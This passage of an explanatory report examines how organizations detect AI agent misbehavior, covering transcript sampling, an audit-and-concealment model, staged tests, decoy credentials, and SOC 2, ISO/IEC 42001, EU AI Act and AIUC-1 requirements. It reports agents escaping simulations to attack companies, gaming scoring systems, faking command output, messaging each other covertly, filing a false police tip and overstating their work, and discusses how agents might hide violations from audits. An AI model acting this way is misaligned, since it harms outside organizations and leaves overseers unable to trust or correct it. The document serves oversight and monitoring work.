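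If N runs include b bad ones and reviewers read n runs at random, the chance that they read at least one bad run is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n ÷ N)ᵇ

The part in brackets is the chance that a particular bad run stays out of the sample, and raising it to the power b gives the chance that all of them do. For the six bad runs in Anthropic's July search, a sample of 1,000 gives

P = 1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ = 0.042,

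or about 4 percent. To reach 95 percent, reviewers would have to read about 55,400 runs, or 39 percent of the total.

Even then, they would probably miss at least one of the three incidents. Four of the six runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. A sample of 55,400 runs has only a 13 percent chance of including a run from all three. Raising that chance to 95 percent would mean reading about 97.5 percent of the runs.

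The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize a bad run when they read it. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents contained about 10 to 34 hours of work, so a reviewer who skimmed one could easily miss the moment the agent left the simulation.

Sampling works well when misbehavior is common. In AISI's case, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were bad, so someone who picked 11 runs at random would have had a 95 percent chance of reading at least one bad run.

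Reading a random sample is also a useful check on a full search. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs that the search did not flag and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the unflagged runs is bad. That would be reassuring if the problem were a common one, but 141,006 runs could still include 140 bad ones.

### Would the prospect of an audit deter an agent?

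Reading a sample of transcripts might be enough if the possibility of an audit kept agents from misbehaving. Economists have long argued that inspections for crime can be rare if the fine is large enough. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out when this argument would apply to AI agents.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider that trains the agent decides how often to audit and how heavily to penalize a violation in the agent's training objective. The agent understands these rules and does whatever leaves it best off.

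An example with made-up numbers shows the main result. The penalty for an exposed violation is 20 points. An audit always exposes a violation that the agent hasn't hidden, but an agent can give up 2 points to hide one, which cuts the chance of exposure to 20 percent. A violation would earn 2 points for each of 100 agents and 8 points for each of another 100.

| | Audit 5% of runs | Audit 20% of runs |
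|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1 point | 4 points |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Agents that violate | 200, all openly | 100, all hiding it |
| Chance of catching each violator | 5% | 4% |
| Violators caught | 10 | 4 |

Quadrupling the number of audits cuts the number of violations in half, but every remaining violator now hides and is slightly less likely to get caught than before. A provider that tracked only the number of violators caught would see a 60 percent drop and overestimate its progress. Gans and Holden add that the remaining violations can do more harm to outsiders because of what agents do to conceal them.

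In this example, raising the penalty above 600 points would deter every agent, even with only 5 percent of runs audited. No employer could fine a person that much, but a provider can write any penalty into an agent's training objective. According to Gans and Holden, rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand which runs the provider will audit, and the provider can take away more than the reward for the task.

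If an agent could erase all the evidence of a violation by giving up 2 points, no penalty would deter it from a violation that gains 8. The provider would have to make erasing evidence harder or the violation less attractive. For instance, it could give 7 points to an agent that stops and reports that a task is impossible. The violation would then gain the agent only 1 point more than stopping, which is less than the 2 points it would lose by erasing the evidence.

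Gans and Holden apply this to the OpenAI incident and conclude that the condition on evidence was met but the other two were not. The worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing only the credit for a task. If they couldn't solve the task honestly, they had no credit to lose. Because OpenAI had set its scoring system in advance, they also stood to gain from finding out how it worked.

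The model is theoretical, and there are good reasons to doubt how far it applies to real agents. Gans and Holden acknowledge that an agent may give up nothing by hiding when it uses the provider's resources, and that a penalty on paper may not change what the agent prefers. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, so Claude may not have faced a choice about whether to hide it. The agent that wrote the police tip was probably not considering the chance of an audit either.

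Most companies rent the AI they use and can't change its training objective, so their reviews can find misbehavior but can't deter it as reviews do in the model. They can still store transcripts where the agent can't change them, and wait until the runs have ended to choose which ones to read, so that the agent can't find out in advance which ones those will be.

### What late discovery is worth

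The discovery was very useful to the organizations that Anthropic's agents attacked, even though it came months late. The runs were over, but stolen credentials can remain usable, and a weak password remains a risk until somebody changes it. The two organizations that Anthropic reached could start repairs only after July 27, because they hadn't known that anything needed repair.

A review can also prevent further cases. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. If somebody had read the first transcript before the next run started, the other three attacks might not have happened. This depends on how soon the review happens, which a company can control more than most things in this area. If it reviews all new transcripts every 30 days, a case will wait 15 days on average and at most 30, plus the time the review takes. The January incident waited at least six months. Monthly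 reviews need not involve more reading than one large search, since reviewers still read each transcript once.

A single search will miss some cases, and the company may never look at those transcripts again. At 70 percent recall, three in ten bad runs would go into storage marked as fine. It makes sense to keep old transcripts and repeat the search when a new kind of misbehavior becomes known, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

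However, companies have a reason not to search their transcripts. The Next Web notes that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. Anthropic's searches led to months of unflattering news and a public rebuke from a police department, while a developer that never read its transcripts would have had nothing to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring regular reviews as well as incident reports.

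## Testing whether your own monitoring works

A company doesn't have to wait for an incident to find out what its monitoring misses. A small security team could test it in three steps:

1. Compare the transcripts of finished runs with the network and cloud logs, to find actions that one record contains and the other lacks.
2. Stage harmless copies of past misbehavior without telling the people who respond to alerts.
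3. Note how far each copy got along the chain from recording to response, and how long each step took.

### Comparing the records

The team picks perhaps 50 finished runs at random and lists every external action, such as an e-mail, an upload or a request to another company's service, once from the transcripts and once from the logs. It then matches the two lists by run, destination and time. This works only if the logs identify each run, so a team whose logs don't should fix that first.

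Suppose, with invented figures, that the logs contain 480 actions, the transcripts contain 450, and 432 appear in both.

Someone who read only the transcripts would miss the 48 actions that appear only in the logs. Many of these will probably come from inside scripts, as in the bibliography check.

The 18 actions that appear only in the transcripts may be missing from an incomplete log, perhaps because nobody turned on logging for that service, or they may never have happened. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to fake the results of their commands, and an agent can also claim work it hasn't done. If an agent claims in its transcript to have checked 400 invoices but the file log shows that it opened 30, comparing the two reveals a false statement that no rule would flag.

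If all 18 turn out to be real, the team can estimate how complete each record is. The logs contain 432 of the 450 actions in the transcripts (96 percent), and the transcripts contain 432 of the 480 in the logs (90 percent). If the gaps in the two records are unrelated, the true number of actions is about

480 × 450 ÷ 432 = 500.

The two records together contain 498 actions, so about two are missing from both. The real number is probably higher because the records often miss the same actions. For example, both records could omit the connections made by a script running on a machine with no network logging.

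### Staging harmless copies

The incidents of 2026 give the team plenty of cases to test with. It should reproduce some that are subtle and some obvious enough that an existing rule ought to flag them.

| Past or hypothetical misbehavior | Harmless copy | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Port sweep inside OpenAI's network | A sweep of a spare server from an agent's machine | Loud |
| Unauthorized administrator account | A new administrator account on an isolated test system | Loud |
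| Agents' message board in a package store | A note to other agents, saved as a file in a shared store | Subtle |
| False tip to the police | A made-up statement sent through a web form that the company owns | Subtle |
| Unrequested phone numbers | A summary with invented customers' numbers, sent to a colleague who knows about the test | Subtle |
| False claim about invoices | A report that claims 400 checks after 30 | Subtle |

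The copies can be very simple. The note that began the message board, as OpenAI quotes it, was "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

It is better to script these actions than to wait for a real agent to misbehave. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during hacking evaluations. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. An agent in a company's normal setup might therefore need thousands of runs to produce a few cases, while a script that uses the agent's account produces one every time. For a monitor that reads transcripts, the team can add the misbehavior to a copy of an ordinary transcript.

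A few people outside the response team have to know about the test. CISA calls these people "trusted agents". They keep a list of the staged cases and their times, so they can step in if a responder is about to shut down a production system or call the police. They can also confirm that an alert is not part of the test.

An exercise should continue after defenders stop the attack, so that it also tests the later defenses. In CISA's 2026 staged attacks, one of the two organizations cut off CISA's red team (the staff who play the attackers). The organization's trusted agents then gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026). The later defenses were weaker, and *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organization's cloud alerts arrived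 only after the red team was already in.

The team also has to clean up afterwards. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise in which the red team got in through a web shell (a hidden page for running commands on a server) that another firm had left behind after an earlier security test.

The team should also test some legitimate actions that look like misbehavior, such as a customer export that a manager approved. Otherwise, responders who stop everything will get a perfect score.

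### Finding the weakest step

Before testing, the team should set the deadline for stopping the action. For each case, it then records the last successful step in the chain.

To decide what to fix, you need to know why nobody responded. At the organization that failed CISA's 2026 test, the red team read the security staff's e-mail and saw low- and medium-severity alerts arrive without a response, Starks reports. Staff did look at one real alert but dismissed it as a false positive because they couldn't identify the server's owner, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). An up-to-date list of server owners might have helped with that alert, but another detection rule would not have.

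Here are invented results for 40 cases. The times are medians for the 14 cases that somebody stopped in time.

| Cases left after each step | Loud | Subtle | All | Time since the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | 20 | 20 | 40 | |
| Recording | 20 | 18 | 38 | 2 seconds |
| Flagging | 19 | 5 | 24 | 6 minutes |
| Judgment | 13 | 3 | 16 | 52 minutes |
| Action in time | 12 | 2 | 14 | 61 minutes |

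Dividing each number by the one above it shows which step is weakest. For all cases together, the results are 95, 63, 67 and 88 percent, so flagging is the weakest step and judgment is nearly as weak. The two weaknesses affect different cases. Rules flagged 19 of the 20 loud cases, but people then misjudged six of those 19. Rules flagged only five of the 18 subtle cases that the company had recorded.

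This company's analysts therefore need more information about what each agent is supposed to be doing, and something has to read the transcripts for subtle cases. Reading the transcripts may help only a little at first. If the company flagged twice as many subtle cases and nothing else changed, it would stop four of the 20 instead of two. The times also suggest that most of the delay comes between the alert and a person's decision.

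Some of these samples are too small to interpret. Three correct judgments out of five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. But the difference between stopping 12 of 20 loud cases and two of 20 subtle ones is much too large to attribute to chance.

### What a perfect score proves

The company might instead catch all 30 of its staged cases. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)³⁰. A company that misses one case in 20 on average would still catch all 30 about 21 percent of the time.

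The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5 percent of the time. That is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

So a monitor that catches 30 out of 30 test cases could still have a true miss rate of up to about 9.5 percent. At that rate, the company in the earlier example would miss nine or ten of its 100 bad runs each day.

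| Staged cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest tests. Missing one case out of 30 raises the bound to about 15 percent, and a company with one miss needs 93 cases in total to get the bound down to 5 percent.

The bound applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If 25 of the 30 cases were obvious and five were subtle, the company has shown only that it misses no more than 45 percent of subtle cases. Repeating the same port sweep 30 times would show very little about whether the monitoring catches other misbehavior.

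### How often companies notice staged attacks

Security Risk Advisors (2026), a consultancy, published results from more than 160 "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together. The exercises included more than 8,300 tests of attack techniques.

| Technique | Logged | Raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service | 70% | 24% |
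| Scheduled tasks that keep an intruder's access alive | 66% | 27% |
| An intruder's control traffic over encrypted web connections | 47% | 10% |
| Reuse of a stolen login ticket | 42% | 16% |

As in the studies of SIEM coverage, companies record far more than they flag. The downloads are the closest match to an agent that misuses permitted access, and about two-thirds of the logged ones raised no alert. Rapid7, a security vendor, explains that defenders in purple-team exercises know about the test from the start. The figures therefore reflect how tools and rules perform, but not whether an unprepared analyst would have judged the alerts correctly.

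Tests that the responders don't know about also cover that step, and the published results are mostly bad. CISA (2023) describes an organization with mature defenses that noticed nothing, even when the red team tried to trigger a response. CISA (2024) describes a long-term test of a federal agency. The red team stayed on the network for five months and then told the defenders itself, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. The organization with the leftover web shell found evidence of the early activity but didn't act promptly. Counting the two organizations tested in 2026, one of the five noticed the attack and responded quickly.

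Five cases can't establish a general rate, especially since CISA rarely publishes these reports and may choose the most instructive ones. But the US Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E, reached a similar conclusion from a larger set in fiscal year 2019. Across nearly 40 assessments and more than 60 tests of new systems, it saw very few instances of rapid detection followed by an effective response.

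A company's opinion of its own security is a poor substitute for a test. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reviews 13 tests on the live systems of British financial firms. It lists poorly tuned monitoring among the weaknesses the testers exploited, though it gives no detection rates. In the same review, firms rated their own threat intelligence work above their targets in every area.

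Security Risk Advisors also found that organizations that ran two to four exercises a year did significantly better. The firm sells such exercises, and companies that test often probably take more care in other ways. OpenAI's report gives a better reason to repeat tests, which is that several unrelated changes over a few days can combine to open a gap. OpenAI recommends that companies use their own AI agents to test their defenses continuously. A company that can't do this could at least repeat its staged cases whenever it changes an agent's model, a log source or a set of rules.

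### Decoy credentials and files

Between tests, a company can leave decoys in place, such as a fake login key in a settings file or a document of invented salaries. No legitimate task needs them, so any use of one gives the company good reason to investigate. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate decoys, adds that a fake credential can still raise an alert after an intruder has taken it elsewhere, even if the theft itself went unnoticed.

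Decoys raise few false alarms because harmless work almost never involves them. The company in the earlier example has 1,000,000 runs a day, 100 of them bad. If 10 of the bad runs use a decoy and one harmless run does so by accident, the precision is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the monitor in that example. But the recall is 10 percent, so decoys can only supplement other monitoring.

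*PHANTOM* treats any contact with a decoy as an unambiguous violation, which is too strict for agents. An agent that has to summarize every document in a folder will open a decoy document along with the rest, and backup software may do the same. An alert should fire when an agent tries to log in with a decoy key, not when it reads the file that contains the key. Several of the agents in the 2026 incidents used credentials that they had found but had not been given. A decoy key can detect this, but it would not have caught the agent that added phone numbers to a summary, because that agent would never have touched the key.

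A decoy credential has to look like the company's real ones. *PHANTOM* warns that decoys made from a standard template, with a generic user name, are easy to recognize. The decoy must also give no access to anything real, and the team should try it now and then to check that the alert still arrives.

### Where staged tests mislead

A team can reproduce in its tests only the failures it has heard of or can imagine. DOT&E found that most of its tests of new systems used much weaker attacks than an advanced adversary would, and it warned that unrepresentative tests can create false confidence. It helps to have someone who didn't write the detection rules invent some of the test cases. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that American agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance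 in October 2026 recommending independent testing for developers of the most advanced AI.

Responders may also suspect a drill. If this makes them more careful than usual, the results will look too good. Worse, they may dismiss a real incident as another test. The team can reduce both problems by spreading the cases over several months, including nights and weekends, and by requiring responders to treat every alert as real until a trusted agent tells them otherwise.

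A real agent may behave better in a test than in ordinary work, because some models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, often suspect that they are being tested. If the team tells the agent to misbehave, it may mention the instruction in its reasoning, which would give a transcript monitor a clue that real misbehavior wouldn't provide.

Real misbehavior discovered by accident has none of these problems. The team should trace each case through the same steps and record the results in a separate table, because a few real misses can reveal a weakness that 40 staged cases didn't.

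## What SOC 2 and the AI standards examine

Customers of a company that runs agents rarely see the results of its staged tests. They usually get a SOC 2 report and sometimes a certificate of compliance with an AI standard.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on management's claims about a company's controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to limit risks. The Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* stresses that this opinion covers only the controls in scope and a stated period. The opinion doesn't guarantee that the company has no security problems.

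An examination has four steps:

1. Management decides which service the report will cover and describes the system behind it. It also chooses among five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report includes security, and the others are optional.
2. Management lists its controls and matches them to the AICPA's criteria for those categories. The criteria are broad, so two companies can meet the same one with quite different controls.
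3. The auditor tests the controls. A Type I examination looks at their design on a single date. A Type II examination also looks at whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.
4. The auditor issues an opinion. A Type II report also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work as described. The opinion can still be favorable if the exceptions are minor.

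EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* explains that management uses the criteria to prepare the report, and the auditor uses the same criteria to evaluate the controls.

A Type I report is weak evidence about monitoring. It could confirm that on June 30 the company had a SIEM, a set of rules and a written procedure for handling alerts, even if nobody had followed the procedure yet.

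How much a SOC 2 report reveals about agents also depends on which categories the company includes. An agent that checks 30 invoices but claims to have checked 400 would fall closest to processing integrity, the category that covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A company can get a SOC 2 report without including that category.

### Evidence that would satisfy the criteria

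The two groups of criteria that matter most for agents are CC6, which covers access, and CC7, which covers system operations, including monitoring. CC6.3 in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to manage access with regard to "least privilege", meaning that each account gets only the access its work requires. CC7.2 requires the company to monitor its systems for "anomalies that are indicative of malicious acts, natural disasters, and errors" and analyze what it finds. CC7.3 requires it to evaluate security events and act on those that turn out to be incidents.

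The word "errors" is broad enough to include much agent misbehavior, regardless of the agent's intent. But the criteria set no minimum detection rate, and the company largely decides what counts as an anomaly.

For the sales agent that summarizes customer data, a company might present the following controls and evidence. (CC7.4 covers incident response, and CC8.1 covers changes to systems.)

| Criterion | Control | Evidence for the auditor |
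|---|---|---|
| CC6.3 | A manager approves the agent's permissions and reviews them every quarter | The approval and two signed reviews |
| CC7.2 | The SIEM collects the agent's logs and runs detection rules on them | SIEM settings, the list of active rules, an example alert |
| CC7.3 | An analyst reviews every alert within one working day | 25 closed alerts, with times and decisions |
| CC7.4 | Staff follow a written plan when an incident occurs | The plan and the records of any incidents |
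| CC8.1 | Someone tests and approves each change to the agent's model or instructions | Change requests with test results |

*How AI Agents Impact SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (McGladrey, 2026), a guide published by Teleport, describes what auditors look for. If a log shows only a shared account or a tool name, they may question who started and approved the action. They often treat a privileged action that no human requested as a major gap. If an agent changes a live system, they commonly expect a documented request, an approval, test results and a plan for undoing the change, as they would for an engineer.

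These expectations would help with some of the recording problems described earlier, such as ten agents sharing one service account. McGladrey also advises companies to keep logs in unalterable storage for at least a year. The criteria set no retention period, and this advice comes from a firm that sells logging products, but following it would have preserved records of Anthropic's January incident until the company found it in August.

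### Six months of misbehavior and a clean report

Suppose the audit period runs from January 1 to June 30, and each day the sales agent sends 20 summaries containing phone numbers nobody requested. By the end of the period, it has sent 3,620.

The manager approved the agent's access to the customer table and the mail system because its job required both, and the two quarterly reviews correctly concluded that it still did. The SIEM collected the agent's log entries and analysts reviewed every alert on time, but the agent's entries looked ordinary and triggered no alerts. The agent's model and instructions changed once, with the proper approval, and the test before the change checked that summaries were accurate and arrived on time.

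Every control in the table worked as described, so the auditor would find no exceptions and would correctly give a favorable opinion. An auditor who compared one of the e-mails with the request might notice the phone numbers, but none of the tests involves opening an e-mail.

If the company declared no incidents during those six months, the auditor has no incident records to test its response plan against, and the report would normally just note that none occurred. A company that fails to notice incidents therefore gives its auditor less to examine.

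A control can also pass an audit when staff see an alert and misjudge it. An auditor who sampled OpenAI's port-sweep alert of June 27 would have found an investigation and a decision to let the test continue. If the control required staff to investigate alerts promptly, it would have passed, even though the decision looks wrong in hindsight. An auditor could object to the decision, but would need to know at least as much about the test as the staff who let it continue.

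### What a sample of 25 can reveal

Auditors usually test a control that people carry out many times a day on a sample, and 25 items is a common size. If analysts fail to review 1 percent of alerts, a random sample of 25 has only about a 22 percent chance of including one of the failures. The same formula that gave the odds for sampling transcripts produces these figures:

| Share of alerts that nobody reviewed | Chance that 25 items reveal it |
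|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

So the sample is good at exposing a control that staff often skip, which is mainly what an auditor wants to know, but it can easily miss occasional failures. A company with 480 alerts a day would have 86,880 over the six months, and a failure rate of 1 percent would leave about 870 of them unread. Even if staff had read all 25 alerts in a sample, the failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

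The more serious problem is that the auditor samples from a list of alerts, which leaves out any run that never raised one. If a company's rules flag 10 percent of subtle misbehavior, the auditor would miss the other 90 percent even if they read every alert from the period. To find those cases, the auditor would have to sample from all the agent's runs and judge what the agent did in each one.

Auditors often test only one instance of an automated control, because they assume that a program that worked once will work the same way until somebody changes it. This assumption makes sense for a rule that blocks e-mails above a certain size, but much less sense for a language model that reads transcripts, because the model can flag one case and miss a similar one. The tuned monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested caught 73 percent of unsafe runs, so it would have about a 73 percent chance of passing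 a test on one randomly chosen unsafe run. An auditor would need a few dozen staged cases to tell that monitor from one that catches 95 percent.

### Which systems are inside the scope

A favorable SOC 2 opinion covers only the system that management described, which may not include the agent a customer wants to use. OpenAI's report, for example, does not cover its Atlas browser.

Research systems are even easier to leave out. A SOC 2 report covers a service that a company provides to others, so management can describe that service accurately without mentioning the environment where the company trains and tests models. Most of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in such environments, which customers don't use. A customer can check the system description to see whether a report covers the research environment. If the description omits it, the auditor's opinion is no evidence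 about whether anyone watches the agents there.

A report's system description may also separate environments more cleanly than they are separated in practice. If research agents can alter a package store that a product's engineers take software from, a problem in the research environment could reach the product, even though the report covers only the product. A customer could reasonably ask what the two environments share.

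Another common gap is the testing of suppliers' controls. Many companies that sell agents use a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The seller's SOC 2 report can "carve out" that developer, which means the report names the services the developer provides but leaves its controls out of the tests. The customer then also needs the developer's report, which may cover a different period.

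A SOC 2 report normally lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells customers not to rely solely on their providers' audits and to have their own configuration of AI services assessed. This is sensible advice for agents, because a customer could collect no records at all even if the vendor's own controls were perfect. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, sends nothing to customers' monitoring software by default.

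### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

None of the current SOC 2 criteria are specific to AI. The AICPA published a draft revision in October 2026. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft adds "points of focus" on how companies govern AI, monitor their models and manage training data. Others cover attacks that manipulate prompts or poison data, telling people when AI produced an output, and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

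Model monitoring and the risks of automated decisions are the points of focus most relevant to a misbehaving agent. Points of focus are less binding than criteria, though. A company and its auditor should consider them when deciding whether the controls meet a criterion, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the controls don't have to address every one. A company could therefore have no control for model monitoring and still satisfy its auditor that its other controls were enough.

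According to EY (2022), the AICPA's previous revision similarly updated the points of focus to account for new threats, but it left the criteria unchanged. The current draft merges some criteria, removes others and adds requirements, but all the AI material that Umesh lists is in the points of focus.

The AICPA is also reconsidering how companies must describe their systems, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). This could matter as much as the new points of focus. If every description had to name the agents that act inside the system and the permissions they hold, customers could at least see which agents the auditor's opinion covered.

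Some auditors think SOC 2 is the wrong tool for checking AI agents. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* argues that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to address the oversight of models. Sensiba, an accounting firm, sells an alternative, so it has a reason to emphasize this gap, but the sales agent's clean report is an example of it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To be certified, a company has to show an outside body that it assesses its AI risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. The standard also has an annex of controls, and a company can exclude those that don't apply if it gives a reason.

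One of these controls, A.6.2.8, covers event logs. Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* lists it among the rules relevant to agents, and gives the example of a company that logs an agent's tool calls but not its reasoning, so investigators can't tell why the agent used a sensitive tool. But the control only requires the company to decide at which stages to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use, so a log of tool calls without reasoning could well satisfy it.

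Another control requires the company to monitor the system in operation, but the standard doesn't specify how many transcripts to read or what share of misbehavior to find. An auditor checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 can establish that someone is responsible for monitoring the sales agent, but the audit doesn't cover whether that person would notice the phone numbers.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

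The AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The sales agent would not normally be one of them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the system, and requires them to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

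The Act specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Logs for other high-risk systems must help identify risks and support monitoring, which leaves the provider a lot of discretion.

Sharif writes in *Agent Audit Trail* that no standard specifies how autonomous agents should log what they do. Formats differ between vendors, two vendors may describe the same action in different terms, and many logs have no protection against later changes. Sharif's proposal and ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI logging, are two attempts to fill this gap. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft covers secure storage, third-party access, log quality, and whether someone analyzes the logs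 in real time or later. A common format would make agents' records easier to search and compare, but someone would still have to search them.

Sharif says the Act applies in full on August 2, 2026, which was the original date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to December 2, 2027, at the latest for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older summaries of the Act's deadlines may therefore be out of date.

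### NIST and financial regulators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in 2026 it began work on standards for agents. Its older catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific about monitoring than anything discussed so far. It has separate controls for recording events and for reviewing the records at intervals the organization chooses. Under an optional addition, the organization also regularly tests its own monitoring tools.

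That addition comes close to requiring evidence of detection. But it is not among the minimum controls federal agencies must adopt, and NIST wrote it to address intruders. An agency could satisfy it with a port sweep and learn nothing about how well its monitoring detects subtle misbehavior.

In finance, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, has consulted on a report about AI. AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, said in its response that the report already addresses unauthorized actions by agents, interactions between several agents, controls on financial transactions, and the sharing of information about incidents and near misses. Sharing this information could help with detection. Other companies could have learned from OpenAI's alert of June 27, for example, if they had heard about it at the time. The Board can't impose rules on banks directly,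 so the report would change what a bank records or reviews only if national regulators acted on it.

### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC)'s standard for agents. Unlike a SOC 2 examination, AIUC-1 certification involves testing how the agent behaves. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter.

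AIUC-1 also requires logging, but this requirement is much less demanding than the tests. According to myctrl.tools, which lists the standard's controls, companies must log inputs, outputs and processing steps so that someone can investigate incidents. The listed frequency is every 12 months. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or example log entries.

A screenshot shows only that logging was on when somebody took it. A screenshot from Copilot Studio in October 2025 would have been good evidence for the certificate, but a month later the log was incomplete again.

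The behavior tests can provide much stronger evidence than 25 closed alerts. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG earned the certificate after more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If these were 900 independent cases and the agent passed all of them, its failure rate in such cases would be at most about 0.33 percent (3 ÷ 900), at 95 percent confidence.

The result still supports only a narrow conclusion. "No critical or major vulnerabilities" does not rule out minor ones, and a tester might well rate an unrequested column of phone numbers as minor. Adversarial scenarios mostly involve somebody attacking or manipulating the agent, but the sales agent misbehaved without any attack. An agent may also behave better than usual if it suspects a test. And a company could switch the agent to a different model between quarterly tests.

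More importantly for monitoring, the tests measure how often the agent misbehaves, not how often its operator would notice. An agent could pass 900 scenarios while its operator had no working alerts, and nobody would know when it eventually did something wrong in a situation the testers hadn't thought of.

Another concern is that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company, as arc42's *AIUC-1* points out. The AICPA has since given it some credibility by offering a joint certification with that company. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, says the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

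### Records, review and proof of detection

The table compares what each scheme requires.

| Scheme | Records | Review of records | Proof that someone would detect misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Yes, in practice | Yes, for anomalies the company finds | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, at least while the system is in use, unless the company justifies an exclusion | General monitoring of the system | No |
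| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, for at least six months | Organizations that use the system must monitor it | No |
| NIST's control catalog | Yes, for federal agencies | Yes, at intervals the agency chooses | Optional tests of monitoring tools |
| Financial Stability Board's report | No binding duty | No binding duty | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Not part of the logging requirement | No, although testers attack the agent |

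Most of the schemes require records, and several require some form of review. None requires a company to measure what share of its agents' misbehavior it catches, probably in part because nobody has agreed on a set of test cases or a passing score. A company could also meet a fixed threshold by testing itself mostly on misbehavior that is easy to detect.

### What certification can add

The best argument for certification is that many failures in 2026 were organizational, and preventing those matters as well as improving detection rates. Anthropic ran hacking tests without its usual monitoring for misuse. OpenAI apparently had no clear rule for when on-call staff should stop an evaluation. In one of CISA's staged attacks, analysts dismissed a real alert because they couldn't find out who owned the server.

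An audit can reveal problems like these. To prepare for one, a company has to list its systems, say who is responsible for each and show which logs it collects. Somebody may then notice that the company never switched on data-event logging in AWS and has no record of who read the customer table. AIUC-1's *Accountability* section also requires documented plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations, including procedures for notifying people. A plan with a deadline might have shortened the nine days Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police that its agent had sent them a false tip.

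The gain could be large for a company that starts with poor records. Suppose its logs contain only 0.3 of all misbehavior in a form that identifies the agent, and preparing for an audit raises this to 0.9. With the same invented rates for the later steps as in the first worked example, the share it catches in time goes from

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.07

to 0.22, three times as much. For subtle cases, which rules rarely flag and people often misjudge, the same improvement would raise the number caught from about two in 500 to five. Better records would also help the company investigate the other 495 if it ever learned about them.

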